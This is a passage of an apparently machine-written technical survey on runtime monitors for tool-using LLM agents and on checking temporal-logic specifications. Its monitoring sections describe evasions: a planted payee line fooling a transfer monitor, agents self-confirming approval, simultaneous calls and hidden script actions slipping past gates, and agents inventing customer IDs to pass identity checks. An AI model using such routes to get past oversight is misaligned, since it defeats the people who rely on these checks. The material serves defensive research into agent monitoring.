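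### Gates without a game

These three systems block calls as a shield does, but none of them solves a game against the environment. They allow a call if some continuation of the trace could still satisfy the policy, even if the agent cannot bring about that continuation. Suppose every charge to a customer must lead to a shipment, and the agent may ship an item only after a stock check finds it available. All three systems would let the agent charge the customer before checking the stock. If the item is then unavailable, the agent cannot comply. A shield computed from a game would require the stock check first.

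This makes no difference for the refund policy, because the agent can always comply by not issuing a refund. The same is true of any policy that only forbids calls until something else has happened.

### Older rule systems

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the call. AgentSpec evaluates the rule when the agent proposes the trigger action. How well this works depends on whether a single call reveals the violation. A single call usually does on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and web pages that the agent reads. AgentSpec caught 96.7 per cent of violations on that benchmark, and VIGIL caught 99.3 per cent. On the 152 runs in the table above, where violations depend more on history, AgentSpec caught 47 per cent and VIGIL 96 per cent.

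In the τ-bench comparison, Agent-C's developers wrote AgentSpec's rules themselves. AgentSpec's language can express some temporal triggers, so better rules might narrow the gap.

ShieldAgent, also from 2025, compiles policy documents into probabilistic rules about actions. The evaluations of Agent-C, VIGIL and ContrAgent do not include it, so it is hard to compare with them.

### Do benchmarks record enough history?

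*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded runs through the first-order monitor MonPoly. It uses five general policies, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out or controlling a device.

The monitor flagged 347 of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark of attacks whose individual calls look harmless. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, it flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks but also 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs.

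These figures are weak evidence for temporal logic. In the AgentDojo runs, the user sends one message at the start and never gets to answer a proposal, so "approved earlier" is always false. The policy then flags every risky action, which a keyword filter could also do. In STAC, users gave permission before the harmful step in only 0.6 per cent of runs. Neither benchmark records timestamps, so neither can test a policy such as "consent within the last 24 hours".

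In τ-bench, by contrast, 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes any data. But τ-bench does not label attacks, so it cannot show how many a policy would catch. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks, and list twelve fields that future benchmarks should record for each event.

When the recordings contain useful history, a policy can use it to reduce false alarms. One refined policy flags a bank transfer only if the payee has not appeared in earlier account data. With GPT-4o, this cut false alarms from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but it also lowered detection of successful banking attacks from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. Across all the models in AgentDojo, the policy removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs.

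### When does a message count as consent?

A more basic difficulty is that the monitor reasons about labels. Consider the policy

G(send ∧ sensitive → O consent),

which forbids the agent to send sensitive text without earlier consent. Someone, or some program, has to decide whether "fine, go ahead" is consent and whether a paragraph about a colleague's illness is sensitive. The formal guarantee is that the labelled trace satisfies the formula. If the classifier misses a sensitive message or detects consent that nobody gave, a real violation passes the check. The opposite mistakes cause false blocks.

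Because of the operator O, a single false detection of consent makes the formula allow every sensitive message for the rest of the run. If a classifier wrongly detects consent in 1 per cent of messages, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one such error in 100 messages is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. For payments, Kekatos and colleagues propose tying each approval to a particular payee and amount, which would limit the effect of an error.

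Even tool names can be hard to label. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into risk classes by keywords, and on a set of 54 hand-labelled names, the keyword results matched the labels exactly for 47. An early version treated "ack", as in "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools.

An attacker can also cause labelling errors. The bank-transfer policy accepts payees from earlier account data, but the monitor looked for that data in message text. One planted line in the right format, naming the attacker's account, made it accept 94 per cent of the 403 transfers it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the agent's own lookup had returned the name. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup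 could still get past this rule.

### Machine-readable events or known error rates

Policies can avoid most labelling errors by referring only to facts that a program can read directly, such as which tool the agent called, whether the call succeeded and who owns an order in the database. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench runs and found that their contracts caught 75.1 per cent. Replacing the most influential label with the correct answer raised this only to 75.4 per cent. They attribute the remaining quarter to behaviour that the contracts do not cover.

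User consent is hard to make machine-readable. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which records the user's approval in the trace. Because the agent itself calls this tool, it could satisfy the formal policy without asking the user. Ferrando's system relies on a separate validator rather than accepting a model's claim of approval as evidence. A confirmation button that writes to the trace without involving the model would serve the same purpose.

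It is also unclear how much such policies can cover. R-Judge is a benchmark of 571 agent records, many of them harmful only because of the content of a text. Kekatos and colleagues flagged 23.6 per cent of its unsafe records with five general policies, and they treat this as a limit on monitors that examine only the structure of a trace. But ContrAgent caught 87 per cent on the same benchmark, using contracts based on R-Judge's list of risks. The low figure therefore seems to be due more to the five policies than to any general limit, although contracts written for one benchmark may do worse elsewhere.

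The other reply is to keep the classifier and state its error rate. If it misses each sensitive message with probability at most 0.001, an agent that tries to send 50 of them without consent has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting any through. This bound holds even if the errors are not independent, provided that the error rate applies to the messages in question. A rate measured on ordinary messages may not hold for text that an attacker wrote to fool the classifier.

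### Several monitors for one agent

Ferrando argues that different policies need different monitors. In his incident-response example, a temporal monitor checks that the agent has a recent approval and a recent backup before it changes a system. A separate program checks where a report is going and whether its text contains a secret key. A decision rule blocks the action if either monitor rejects it.

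In a scripted test with six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones, the temporal monitor and the text checker each let two unsafe requests through when used alone. Together they blocked all six. They blocked no safe requests, alone or together. In one case, the temporal monitor received a false label marking a report as free of secrets, but the text checker found a key in the report.

The test supports using several sources of evidence more than using several formalisms. A single temporal monitor could have caught the same requests if it had received two more propositions, one for an approved destination and one for the key. Separate monitors still have a practical advantage because the temporal monitor never needs access to the confidential text.

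### False blocks and unfinished tasks

VIGIL's false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would be a bigger problem in practice than in its test set, where almost half the runs were violations. If only one run in 100 were a violation, 1,000 runs would produce about 10 correct alerts and 99 false ones. Some false alarms came from translating skills into formal rules. One skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the formal rule left out "bulk" and flagged a change to a single appointment. ContrAgent's contracts for SOPBench did better on recorded safe runs, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent for 19 of 23 models.

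A correct block can also leave the task unfinished. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested agents with a safety layer on τ-bench, using two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The safety layer stopped up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely. After a block, the agents recovered at most 21 per cent of the time, and almost never in the complex shop tasks. They often invented customer IDs to get past the identity check.

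Dantas and colleagues point out that this finding rests on a single study and needs replication. Agent-C's results suggest that the loss is avoidable. With Qwen3-8B, a model similar in size to GLM-4-9B, Agent-C raised the share of shop tasks completed within the policy from 11.3 to 42.1 per cent. Its rules compare the verified customer with the order's owner in the database, so an agent cannot satisfy them by inventing an identifier. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, but the studies also used different models, and neither tested the other's system.

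Some agents give up after an action is blocked. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent lowered the success rate from 90 to 83 per cent because the agent did not try again after receiving the explanation for the block.

### Actions outside the monitored interface

A monitor of tool calls doesn't record what happens inside a tool. VIGIL missed a violation in which the agent ran a script called secure_archive.py. The policy required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file, but the script did both without a check. The trace contained only the call to the script. Recording file operations inside the sandbox would expose such steps but create more events to label.

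Simultaneous calls can also get past a monitor. Suppose a policy allows at most two transfers and the agent has made one. If the agent proposes two more at once, and the monitor checks both before either takes effect, it treats each as the second transfer and allows both. Ferrando's proof that a gate prevents violations therefore assumes that the system checks and executes one action at a time. It also assumes that a monitor failure, such as a timeout, blocks the action.

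Harm can also occur without any forbidden call. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, and others put the attacker's text into its reply to the user. In the remaining 18 per cent, the agent made a harmful call whose arguments were all legitimate values. ContrAgent can match patterns in the model's replies, but a harmful reply does not have to contain any particular words.

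## What happens when the specification or its assumptions are wrong?

All the methods so far take the formula as given. A model checker can prove the wrong formula, and a synthesis tool can build a controller that satisfies it but does the wrong thing. Tools can detect some mistakes, such as a formula that holds for a trivial reason or one that no controller can satisfy. People find other mistakes only by comparing the formula with what they wanted.

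### Formulas that hold for a trivial reason

Suppose an engineer checks G(r → F g) on a model of an arbiter in which a wiring mistake keeps the request r false forever. The implication then holds vacuously at every step, so the model checker reports success even if the arbiter can never issue the grant g.

A vacuity check replaces part of the formula to make it harder to satisfy, then runs the model checker again. In G(r → F g), replacing F g with "false" gives G(r → false), which is equivalent to G ¬r. If the model satisfies this too, no request ever occurs, so the original formula holds regardless of the grants. If it does not, the counterexample is a trace that contains a request. Since the original formula holds, the trace also contains the grant that answers the request, and the engineer can inspect it as an example of how the model satisfies the formula.

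The left side of an implication must become "true" instead, because that makes the formula harder to satisfy. Replacing r this way gives G F g. The arbiter that alternates grants and ignores requests passes this check, so it satisfies the original formula whether or not anyone makes a request. That may be acceptable. But if r never occurs, the fault is usually in the model, such as a missing connection or too strict a limit on the inputs. The engineer should then repair the model rather than the formula.

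A synthesized controller chooses its outputs but not its inputs, so a valve controller can satisfy G(open → X close) by never opening the valve. Adding a formula such as G(low → F open) fixes this by requiring the controller to eventually open the valve whenever the tank is running low.

### Requirements that conflict

A realizability check can detect that requirements conflict, but not which ones. To find them, a tool can compute an unrealizable core, which is a set of formulas that no controller can satisfy together but that becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. The simplest method removes each formula in turn and leaves it out if the remaining formulas are still unrealizable.

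For example, the specification of an arbiter with four clients might require mutual exclusion, a one-step deadline for each client and no unrequested grants. The method can drop the rule against unrequested grants and then client 1's deadline, because the arbiter still cannot meet the other three deadlines under mutual exclusion. It has to keep the rest. Removing another deadline would leave only two, which the arbiter can meet, and removing mutual exclusion would let it grant to every client at once. The core is therefore mutual exclusion and the deadlines of clients 2, 3 and 4. Any other three deadlines would also form a core with mutual exclusion, so dropping a single deadline does not repair the specification. The engineer must drop two deadlines or extend all four to three steps.

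A counterstrategy, which is a winning strategy for the environment, shows how the conflict arises. Consider an arbiter for one client that must answer every request but may not grant while the bus is busy:

G(r → F g) ∧ G(busy → ¬g), with inputs r and busy.

The environment wins by sending a request at step 0 and keeping the bus busy forever. An engineer who plays the arbiter against this strategy can see that granting the request violates one formula and never granting it violates the other.

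A common repair is to add an assumption that rules out the counterstrategy. Each of these makes the specification realizable:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G ¬r | The client never requests |
| G ¬busy | The bus is never busy |
| G F ¬busy | The bus is free again and again, forever |
| G(r → F ¬busy) | After every request, the bus is free then or later |

The first two assumptions exclude most of the situations the arbiter is meant to handle. The last is the weakest assumption about the inputs that works, because any input sequence that violates it leaves some request with no later opportunity for a grant. A tool can generate such candidate assumptions, but it can't determine whether they are true of the real bus. Even the weakest is false if another device crashes while holding the bus. An engineer who expects such crashes should change the design instead, for example by letting the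 arbiter take the bus back after 100 steps.

### Controllers that make the assumption fail

Now give the arbiter another output, lock, which keeps the bus busy for the next step. The specification becomes

(G(lock → X busy) ∧ G F ¬busy) → (G(r → F g) ∧ G(busy → ¬g)).

The intended controller never locks the bus and grants whenever the bus is free. But a controller that locks the bus at every step and never grants also satisfies the formula. The bus is then busy from step 1 on, so the assumption G F ¬busy is false and the implication is true. The stricter treatment of single-step rules in GR(1) does not prevent this, because neither the environment nor the controller breaks such a rule.

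A vacuity check exposes this controller because the formula still holds when the guarantees are replaced with "false". The check would miss a controller that starts locking only after the first request, because the assumptions can hold on traces without requests. A stricter check requires that every finite trace of the controller have some continuation that satisfies the assumptions. Synthesis can include this requirement in the game, so that the controller never makes it impossible for the environment to satisfy the assumptions. Where practical, a simpler remedy is to assume only things that the outputs cannot influence. Here, the engineer could also limit how many steps in a row the arbiter may lock the bus.

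### When the environment breaks an assumption

The three-client arbiter can meet its one-step deadlines if no two clients request in the same step. The specification requires it to meet them only if this assumption always holds, so once two clients request together, the arbiter can do anything without violating the specification. Robust synthesis looks for a controller whose violations of its guarantees stay in proportion to the environment's violations of the assumptions.

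One way is to keep mutual exclusion as an unconditional rule and add a counter to the game. Each step with simultaneous requests adds one to the counter, and each missed deadline subtracts one. The system loses if the counter falls below zero. It can win by granting to a client that is due, or to a requesting client if none is due, and by dropping any request whose deadline has passed. Simultaneous requests leave at most two clients due at the next step, so the arbiter misses at most one deadline and is then back on schedule. For example, if all three clients request at step 0, client 1 gets its grant at once, client 2 gets one at step 1, and client 3 misses its deadline. Ten steps with simultaneous requests therefore cause at most ten missed deadlines, however long the run is.

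Client 3 then gets nothing until it asks again. If the arbiter must also answer every request eventually, a single bad step can lead to infinitely many missed deadlines. Suppose that at every later step, the one client that is neither due nor late makes a request. The arbiter can serve the late client only by making the due client late, and it must then serve that client late too. Someone therefore has to decide whether an unanswered request is worse than repeated missed deadlines.

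A monitor can report simultaneous requests as they happen, so an operator knows that the original guarantee no longer applies. It can never report a violation of G F ¬busy. An assumption of that kind needs a deadline before a monitor can detect a violation.

### How well people read and write temporal logic

None of these checks catches a formula that is consistent and realizable but has the wrong meaning. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how often that happens. The project began after a robotics researcher made a mistake while introducing LTL at a colloquium, and neither he nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed.

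A first round with 90 students produced test questions. Three more groups then translated short requirements into LTL and short formulas into English.

| Group | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when reading LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 47% | 24% |

These rates probably overstate how often people go wrong in ordinary work, because the researchers selected questions that had caused the most trouble in the first round. The same few misunderstandings kept recurring:

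- Leaving out G was the most common error in writing. Someone who writes r → F g for "every request gets a grant" has covered only a request at step 0.
- Many people thought that x U y could hold even if y never happened, which is the meaning of "weak until".
- Others thought that x U y required x to become false when y became true. In fact, x may stay true.

Another mistake was to add an operator, as in G(red) U ¬red. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but it is true whenever red is false at step 0, because the left side of "until" then doesn't have to hold.

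People also make errors specific to finite traces. For example, no finite trace satisfies G X red, because the last step has no next one. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected over 3,000 answers in five surveys for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. The share of formulas written wrongly ranged from 21 per cent among students on a course about LTLf to 66 per cent among students who had only a textbook. The share was 34 per cent in a survey of 24 people at or around a research symposium on finite-trace logics, though only 11 of them described themselves as knowledgeable about LTLf.

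Checking whether a specification is good enough is harder than translating it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people about a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each of 30 specifications in signal temporal logic, participants judged whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing would give about 33 per cent.

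Participants had a dangerous tendency to call specifications valid, so when a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Showing the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. The 13 people familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), accuracy was 65 per cent, and active learning, a standard teaching method, did not improve it significantly.

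### Learning a formula from examples

People who cannot write the formula may still recognise good and bad behaviour. The learning problem that Neider and Roy survey is to find the smallest formula that is true of every accepted trace and false of every rejected one. The size requirement matters because a large enough formula can simply list the differences between the examples. Let φ(u, v) describe the first step at which an accepted trace u differs from a rejected trace v. Then "for some u, φ(u, v) holds for every v" fits the examples perfectly and says nothing useful about other traces. (The survey prints "some" and "every" the other way round, which does not work.)

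One method uses a SAT solver to check whether any formula of size 1 fits the examples, then size 2, and so on. Other methods enumerate formulas directly or train neural networks. Neural networks can handle large, noisy data sets but may return a formula that contradicts some examples. If the examples include only accepted traces, the smallest formula that fits is always "true", so the learner has to look for the most specific formula of a given size instead.

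A small sample can easily mislead the learner. Suppose a user accepts a request followed by a grant and rejects a request followed by nothing. The formula F g fits both traces. If the user also accepts a trace on which nothing happens, F g no longer fits, but r → F g does. Only a rejected trace with an unanswered request at a later step shows that the G in G(r → F g) is needed.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, let the learner choose the traces. It keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far, picks two that disagree on some trace, and asks whether that trace is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one formula. In their example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. At one point, the learner was comparing

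G(pickup → F X deliver) and G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

When asked, the user rejected a trace with two pickups followed by one delivery. Only the first formula accepts that trace, so the first formula was wrong.

The learner identified all 36 target formulas when it compared all the remaining candidates. In addition to ten initial traces, it needed an average of about six questions, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. A program that always answered correctly stood in for the user. With a human user, the learner may need more questions, and a wrong answer could eliminate the right formula.

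### Translating English with language models

Early tools for translating English into temporal logic parsed restricted English with hand-written rules. In 2023, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues presented nl2spec, which used a large language model and let the user correct the translation interactively. A translation can be a valid formula and still have the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7 per cent of a specialised translator's outputs were valid formulas, but only 27.8 per cent were equivalent to the intended formula. On the same test, the general-purpose model GPT-4o (2024), given five examples in its prompt, produced valid formulas 78.2 per cent of the time and equivalent ones 14.7 per cent.

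Newer models do much better. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested models on translating robot instructions and counted a translation as correct only if it was equivalent to the reference formula. The table shows the percentage of correct translations, with the two large models run only once each.

| Translator | Visiting places and handling objects | Formula structures absent from training data | Commands for a mine rover |
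|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Small local translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |

The small translator starts from a classifier with 421 million parameters. For the first and last benchmarks, it answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid some place, and a program puts the answers into templates such as G ¬a. Its output is always a valid formula, but it cannot express requirements that its templates don't cover. It takes about a second per instruction on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

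The middle column is lower because its formulas have more deeply nested operators. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 5,900 randomly generated formulas, each paired with an English sentence. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 69 per cent right. Some of the apparent errors were faults in the English. The team reviewed sentences that every model had "mistranslated", and correcting the faulty ones raised the average score by about ten points.

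Faulty test data is a wider problem. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) found that 76 of the 100 test pairs in one widely used data set also appeared in its training data. Other sentences had more than one reasonable meaning. "First go to a, then proceed to b and stay there" could mean F(a ∧ F G b), which allows a visit to b before a, or it could mean that formula together with ¬b U a, which rules out such a visit.

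Real requirements are also longer. Saha and colleagues tested four model-based translators on an existing benchmark whose sentences average nine words, and all four agreed on the meaning of 87 per cent of them. For sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, they agreed on 25 per cent. When the translators disagree, NeuroSTAR computes traces on which their formulas differ, has a judge compare those traces with the text, and sends the verdicts back to the translators. Its final formulas met a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness on 89 of 106 laws.

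A translation can also be incomplete. Newcomb and Ochoa, in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), gave models a rule that only the user who started a call may talk, while the others can only listen. The models often formalised only the part about talking or only the part about listening.

### Does the problem just move into the specification?

Critics of formal methods object that a proof only moves the problem from whether the program is right to whether the formula is right. The studies above support this objection, and language models can make matters worse if they write the formula after seeing the program, because a formula derived from a bug will not reveal that bug. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), a study of contracts for ordinary programs rather than LTL, found that models had difficulty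 telling a specification that matched the requirement from one that only matched a faulty implementation.

Defenders reply that people can inspect, test and reuse a formula. The evidence is weakest for inspection. Reading LTL is easier than writing it, but Siu and colleagues found that reviewers tend to approve what they see, and that translating the formula into English did not help. This is a reason to be cautious about Bayat and colleagues' system, which translates each formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it.

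Testing looks more promising. Vacuity and realizability checks need no human judgement, and traces that distinguish candidate formulas need judgement only about concrete behaviour. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) use such traces in *Eventually, Understanding*. For "the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first", two candidates are r ∧ F G ¬r and ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r). Only the first accepts a trace on which the light is on for the first two steps and then stays off, and a user can reject that trace without knowing any LTL. In their study, people with almost no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 classifications to deal with three candidates and 13 to deal with nine. Siu and colleagues had similarly recommended showing people several specifications to choose from, so that they do not simply approve the one in front of them.

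Engineers can use the same formula to check each new version of a design and then to monitor the finished product, so one correction improves every later use. But an error in the formula can also carry over to each use. If an engineer synthesizes a controller from a wrong formula and then model-checks it against the same formula, the check will pass. A second formula, written from the original requirement without reference to the first, would have a better chance of exposing the error.

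The objection that a proof depends on the formula is therefore correct, but a short formula can be tested in ways that would be much harder to apply to a whole program. Distinguishing traces, however, can separate only candidate formulas that a person or program has proposed, and only by events that are represented by propositions. The robot's formula has propositions only for pickups and deliveries, so no trace over those two propositions could show the user that the robot is also allowed to drop the object on the way.
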